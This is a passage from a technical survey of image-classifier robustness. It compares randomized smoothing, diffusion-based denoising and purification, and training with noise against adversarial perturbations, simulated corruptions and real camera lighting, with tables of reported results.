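A Euclidean radius is a poor match for the usual attack budget, which lets every value change by a few grey levels. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 12.2. To certify that radius with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full pixel range, even if the base classifier were right on every copy.

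Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image reduces the noise to a quarter, so the image can tolerate four times as much noise as a 56 by 56 version. The radius is then four times as large, but so is the length of a change that shifts every value by the same amount, so the guarantee per value stays the same. Averaging also removes detail, which limits how much noise an image can tolerate. With σ at 3.2, reducing the noise to 0.2 would require averaging 16 by 16 blocks, leaving about as much detail as a 14 by 14 image.

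The problem is already serious on CIFAR-10, where a budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a length of up to 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained networks classify over 70% correctly under known attacks at 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable because the certificate has to cover every perturbation up to that length, including large changes to a few pixels that the attack budget forbids. An image without a certificate may also still withstand every attack.

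Other kinds of noise suit other norms, as Cohen and colleagues expected. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives results for limits on the sum of changes. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1 and networks trained with noise, an earlier method with uniform noise certified 59.4% of images and one with Laplace noise certified 38.8%. Without such training, both were close to the 10% expected from guessing.

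### Removing the noise before classifying

Most existing classifiers were not trained with strong noise. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept an ordinary ImageNet classifier unchanged and placed a denoiser in front of it. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 4% to 33%. When they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier, using similar networks as stand-ins, certified accuracy still reached 31%. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services whose networks they could not inspect.

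This denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had to remove the adversarial perturbation. Their autoencoder was defeated by an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together. Such an attack cannot succeed here within the certified radius, because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single base classifier.

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, so it can serve as the denoiser without further training. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined one with a large existing classifier and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but the classifier was more accurate when the model removed it all in one step.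 Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps destroy information about the original image because each step adds new noise.

### Certified results up to 2026

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first three rows are the original result of Cohen and colleagues, followed by those of Salman and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues. The fourth is from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, in which Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to give similar internal representations to the same image at different noise levels. The last is from Sun and colleagues.

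| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Denoiser and ordinary classifier (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | not reported |
| Diffusion model and large classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Consistent representations (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Noise level chosen for each image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

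Lei and colleagues' method beat their own rerun of the 2022 diffusion method at every radius, with classifiers of about the same size. Their claim to beat diffusion-based methods at every radius doesn't hold for another one they ran, which takes a majority vote over five predictions for each noisy copy. That method did slightly better at 0.5, with 64.6%, though it needed 52 minutes per image. The original 2022 result is also higher at 0.5 and 1.0, but the rerun reached only 61.0% at 0.5, which suggests that much of the original 71.1% came from the larger classifier. Lei and colleagues' lead over the original result at 1.5 and 2.0 is two or three points, which is small for a test on 500 images. The speed gain is clearer. Their largest network took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 copies, while the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000.

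Diffusion models do less well at large radii. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. A later study offers a likely reason. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that

denoised image = clean image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

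In denoised smoothing, the same relative error in a diffusion model's noise estimate does more damage when the noise is strong, and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. One remedy is to search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. This reportedly gave new best certified accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also improves denoised smoothing, mainly at large radii, by retraining 1% of the classifier's weights on ImageNet.

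Two papers from 2026 also make certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* estimates how noise passes through a network by treating the network as locally linear, which makes certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* uses the internal representations of existing networks. On ImageNet, its method outperforms all the others in the paper's comparison except those that use diffusion models, and it is 9 to 12 times faster than those.

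### Purification without a vote

Diffusion purification also adds noise and then removes it, but it usually classifies the result once and has no certificate. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. The added noise is meant to hide the adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model is meant to then restore the picture's content. Premise 3 is a similar claim about a camera, except that a camera has no generator to repair the damage.

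DiffPure is difficult to attack properly because its noise changes on every run and an attacker has to compute a gradient through many denoising steps. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later researchers found this too high, and that one re-evaluation measured 45.83%. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier adaptive tests insufficient and developed a stronger attack, which requires a lot of computation.

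Tests in *Keep It Real* (2025) show how misleading a weak attack can be. The first attack replaced the diffusion model with a simpler network when computing gradients. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 69%, higher than without the attack, so the gradients were useless. Another attack, on a weaker version with nine diffusion steps, left an average of 28.1% of the initially correct images still correct. That attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

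These lower scores are consistent with the certified results for diffusion models. A certificate at a radius of 0.5 covers much smaller perturbations than a budget of 8/255 allows, and it applies to a vote over thousands of copies rather than to one purified image. A purification defence might well withstand larger perturbations than anyone can certify, but researchers can only test that by attacking it.

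### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues object to certifying a classifier by sampling noise. They argue that random perturbations so rarely cross a nearby flat boundary in high dimensions that a tester would need exponentially many samples to find even one error, and could mistake a vulnerable classifier for a safe one.

Their argument holds for noise of a fixed total length, but randomized smoothing fixes σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. At σ = 0.5, the noise crosses a flat boundary 0.5 away on 16% of draws, whatever the size of the image. A hundred noisy copies would almost certainly reveal errors, and the certified radius would correctly be no more than about 0.5.

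The objection is also wrong about the purpose of sampling, which is to certify the smoothed classifier rather than to find the base classifier's errors. Suppose a small pocket of error lies 0.02 from an image, and none of 100,000 noisy copies lands in it. The base classifier is still unsafe, because an attacker could move the image into the pocket. But at σ = 0.5, 100,000 correct copies certify a radius of about 1.9 for the vote, so that move cannot change the vote, which the system uses instead of a single answer from the base classifier.

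The objection does apply to noise that is too weak. If the noise on a 224 by 224 image had a total length of only 5, σ would be about 0.013, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius would be at most 0.05. The number of samples needed also grows very quickly as the radius increases relative to σ. High dimension therefore makes certification harder, but mainly because the classifier has to work in stronger noise.

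### Rotation, blur and lighting

Common physical distortions change an image by far more than any of these certified radii. Darkening a 224 by 224 colour image by a tenth moves it a Euclidean distance of about 19 if its typical pixel value is 0.5. A slight rotation or blur changes the pixels along every edge. The smoothed classifier may still recognise the distorted image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

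A certificate could in principle apply to an attack on a printed picture if its radius covered the difference between a photograph of the clean print and one of the adversarial print taken under the same conditions. A perturbation of 8 levels on every value has a length of 12.2 before printing, so the printer and camera would have to remove most of it for the difference to fall within a certified radius of 2.

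Researchers can instead smooth over the distortion. Suppose the classifier takes a vote over copies of an image, each with its overall brightness shifted by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two brightness shifts add up to another brightness shift, just as two perturbations add up to another perturbation, so the same theorem applies. If the leading class wins 90% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, no shift smaller than 0.26, or about 65 grey levels, can change the answer, provided that no pixel value is cut off at black or white. As a perturbation of the pixels, that shift would have a length of about 99. The guarantee can cover such a large perturbation because it applies only to shifts in overall brightness, and it gives no protection against an adversarial perturbation.

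Rotation is harder because software has to resample the turned image onto the pixel grid. Rotating a picture by 10° and then by 5° doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15°, so a proof has to account for the difference. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes methods that certify robustness to rotations and translations, and others that cover a wider range of transformations.

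Another option is to add the noise to the internal coordinates of an image generator, where a small step can alter a meaningful property of the picture. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies several classifiers this way and finds that, as with pixels, stronger noise generally lowers accuracy and increases the average radius. The radius applies to the generator's coordinates, so the certificate covers only pictures that the generator can produce. This would exclude most small pixel perturbations, including adversarial ones.

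## Whether training with noise protects against ordinary physical distortions

Most of the dark, blurred or heavily compressed pictures that a classifier receives do not come from an attacker. An engineer might train a network with noise just to help it classify such pictures, and this could work even where noise fails as a defence against attacks.

### A benchmark of simulated distortions

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A program applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, each at five strengths. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. The rest are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure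 how well they handle unfamiliar distortions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each one compares the network with AlexNet:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths / the same sum for AlexNet

Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 80% of foggy images on average and a newer network on 60%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75%. The mean corruption error is the average of these values over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

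Much of that improvement may come from better accuracy in general. AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% of clean images, and ResNet-50 on 23.9%. If the newer network in the example is ResNet-50, fog raises its error rate by almost as much as AlexNet's (36.1 points versus 36.5). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative score from the added errors alone. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7%, but its relative score was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

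### Well-tuned noise

Early attempts to improve these scores by training with noise had little success. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that the strength of the noise was crucial. They took a trained ResNet-50 and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the images. Very strong noise worked best, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, or 128 grey levels. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

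The table shows accuracy on selected ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over the five strengths. The last column is for a ResNet-50 that another group trained adversarially.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 21% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 21% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% | 31% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 30% |
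| Snow | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 6% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 51% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 8% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 53% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 56% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.4% | 29.1% |
| The 12 that are not noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 32.0% |

The last row is the fairest test of training with noise, because Gaussian noise is itself one of the corruptions and this row covers only distortions the network had never seen. The gain of almost five points is a real benefit, but it comes mostly from blur, pixelation and compression, and there is no gain on fog, brightness or contrast. ResNet-50 is now an old network, but comparing versions of the same network is a good way to isolate the effect of training.

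The adversarially trained network's low average is partly due to its lower accuracy on clean images, which was 60.5%. Corruption lowered its accuracy by about 31 points on average, compared with about 36 for the ordinary network. But its accuracy on fog and contrast fell by far more than this can explain. Rusak and colleagues found the same large drop in an adversarially trained ResNet-152, whose accuracy in fog was 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

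### Fine detail and broad patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), offers an explanation for this pattern. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves. A high-frequency wave alternates between light and dark every pixel or two, and a low-frequency wave changes slowly across the picture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally. Training with noise therefore teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, where the noise is stronger than the photograph's own signal, and more on broad patterns.

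This helps when a corruption mainly affects fine detail, but a loss of contrast affects the broad patterns. If contrast is halved around a mid-grey of 128, a pixel at 200 falls to 164 and one at 56 rises to 92. The changes, −36 and +36, form a faint negative of the picture, so they have the same frequencies as it does. Fog also acts mostly on low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues tested four kinds of training on CIFAR-10 images with the same kinds of corruption. "Varied changes" means training with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations, from which they removed brightness and contrast changes.

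| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarial training | Varied changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

They also tested the explanation more directly by adding noise of a fixed total length, limited to certain frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the network trained with noise or the one trained adversarially. Those two networks did far better than the ordinary network when the noise contained only high frequencies.

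Training with noise does not always cause large losses on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost about nine points on each, but Rusak and colleagues' network lost at most two. One plausible reason is that Rusak and colleagues left half of the training images clean, while Yin and colleagues added noise to all of them.

Frequency also fails to predict how training with noise affects accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to do without high frequencies but not low ones, because the low ones make up most of the picture. The arrangement of the waves probably matters too, since fog looks very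 different from random noise with the same frequencies.

Networks also differ in how sensitive they are to each frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from the gradient and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

### Noise shaped like the distortion

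If plain noise helps only against some distortions, an engineer could try to match the noise to the distortion. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did this inside a network. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, then compared one layer's activations for clean and distorted versions of the same images. They used the differences to calculate a covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If motion blur tends to raise one activation when it lowers another, the matching noise tends to do the same.

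They then added noise with this covariance to the layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on clean images. For comparison, they also used plain noise, which changes every activation independently and by the same typical amount. The table shows accuracy with noise in the second of the network's three convolutional layers.

| Distortion | No noise | Plain noise | Matched noise |
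|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Black square over part of the image | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% |
| Contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Snow | 50% | 49% | 79% |
| Elastic stretching | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Matched noise helped a great deal against every distortion except elastic stretching. Plain noise helped little and made brightness changes harder to handle, which fits the earlier results for noise in the input. Noise worked best in the convolutional layers and less well in the fully connected layers that follow them.

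The gains mostly disappeared for distortions other than the one used to design the noise. Noise matched to motion blur, for example, gave little or no help against other distortions. Some gains transferred between Gaussian noise and impulse noise (randomly placed extreme pixels), and between snow and brightness. An engineer would therefore need to know which distortion to expect and have examples of it. The engineer could also train directly on those examples, which would be a more demanding comparison than plain noise.

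Noise designed to defend against attacks transferred much better. Noise matched to one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the others, and noise matched to the effect of Gaussian noise in the input worked almost as well. Adversarial training was still more effective. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, an adversarially trained network reached 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the network with matched noise.

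### Photographs from real cameras

Simulated corruptions are applied to good photographs, but a real camera may never record some of the information those photographs contain. If two surfaces are bright enough for values of 280 and 340, the camera records both as 255, its maximum, and later processing can't recover the difference. Several recent benchmarks therefore use new photographs instead of altering existing ones.

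The first of these, ImageNet-ES, came from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). It contains 202,000 photographs of pictures on a screen, taken with different camera settings and with the room lights on or off. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) added a version for which they printed 1,000 pictures on A4 paper and photographed each under six kinds of lighting, with automatic exposure and with 27 manual settings. In the table, "best guess" means the system took all 27 manual photographs and kept the one on which the network was most confident.

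| Network | Original files | Screen, automatic exposure | Print, automatic exposure | Print, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained with many distortions | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 networks | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

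The last two networks named are large models, trained on at least 142 million images. They did much better than ResNet-50, but the better of them still lost 32 points on prints. Kurakin and colleagues had found losses of only 1 to 11 points when they photographed clean prints in normal indoor light. The more difficult lighting probably explains most of the difference, because changing the camera settings recovered much of the loss. Premise 3, that photographing a print preserves its content, therefore depends heavily on lighting and exposure.

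The second version of ResNet-50 was trained on images with a wide variety of artificial changes, and it was about twice as accurate on prints as the first. But it was also trained on a larger set of images, which may explain some of the improvement.

Simulated lighting may be a poor substitute for real lighting. Im, Lee and colleagues (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original image files to 49.0% on photographs of the images displayed on screens and 37.7% on photographs of prints. They also tested seven methods that adapt the model to each new photograph, partly by making altered copies of it. Adding artificial changes of hue, saturation and brightness to those copies made all seven methods less accurate on the screen photographs, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. Combining predictions from several real exposures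 raised accuracy to 87.9% on screens and 67.3% on prints.

For their benchmark, *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged 100 scenes of real objects, such as cups and keyboards, and took 37,558 photographs of them in bright and dim light with a wide range of camera settings. On well-exposed photographs, people who saw each image for only a fifth of a second answered up to 89% of questions about the objects correctly. The best of 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, reached 80%.

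Over all exposures, the order was reversed: the best model scored 77% and people scored 66%. People could see almost nothing in the darkest photographs, but some models still gave correct answers. On overexposed photographs, people did better than nearly all the models. Even when small changes in camera settings left photographs looking essentially the same, the five best image classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of the groups of such photographs.

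One of the classifiers still recognised over 70% of objects in photographs that were almost completely black or white. It had trained on two billion images with very few artificial changes, so training on many varied photographs can apparently provide robustness that engineers have sought from noise. All these models date from about 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. A newer benchmark, *Allegory of the Cave* (2026), tests whether vision-language models lose information in poor light or very high-contrast scenes. Its 2,183 examples pair ordinary images with the camera's sensor measurements.

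### Average distortions and chosen perturbations

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish robustness to common corruptions, which is an average over many distortions, from robustness to attacks, which depends on the worst perturbation within a size limit. A network that handles 99 out of 100 distortions perfectly and fails completely on the last would average 99%, but an attacker who could choose the distortion would always succeed. A network that resists every perturbation within a small size limit may still fail in fog or dim light.

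Rusak and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness in the same networks. The "learned noise" in the table came from a small second network that kept adjusting the noise distribution to cause as many errors as possible while the classifier trained. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Under attack |
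|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 58.5% |

The network with the best result under attack has the worst result on ImageNet-C. But training with noise improved both results, so resistance to attack and resistance to distortion overlap. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' finding that a network's errors on noisy images often predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The gain under attack is still small in absolute terms, because the usual ImageNet test allows perturbations 16 times as large as this one did.

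Greater tolerance of random noise does not always make a network much more accurate under attack. The typical length of Gaussian noise needed to change the network's answer was 39 after ordinary training, 75 after training with Gaussian noise and 137 after training with learned noise. Switching from Gaussian to learned noise nearly doubled this length but raised accuracy under attack by only half a percentage point.

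A failed defence against attacks can still be useful against ordinary distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. They gave it sequences of images that changed slightly from frame to frame, such as by blur, snow or a small rotation. Its predicted label changed 41% less often than that of a comparable network without the defence. A survey by Gupta and Passerone (2025), *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, accordingly treats robustness to noisy or distorted inputs and robustness to adversarial attacks as separate requirements.

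Yin and colleagues also found that perturbations against an ordinary network contained more fine detail than photographs do, as Gu and Rigazio had inferred. But the perturbations covered all frequencies, and the network was sensitive to changes at all but the very lowest. An attacker can therefore still use coarser patterns when images are blurred or JPEG-compressed.
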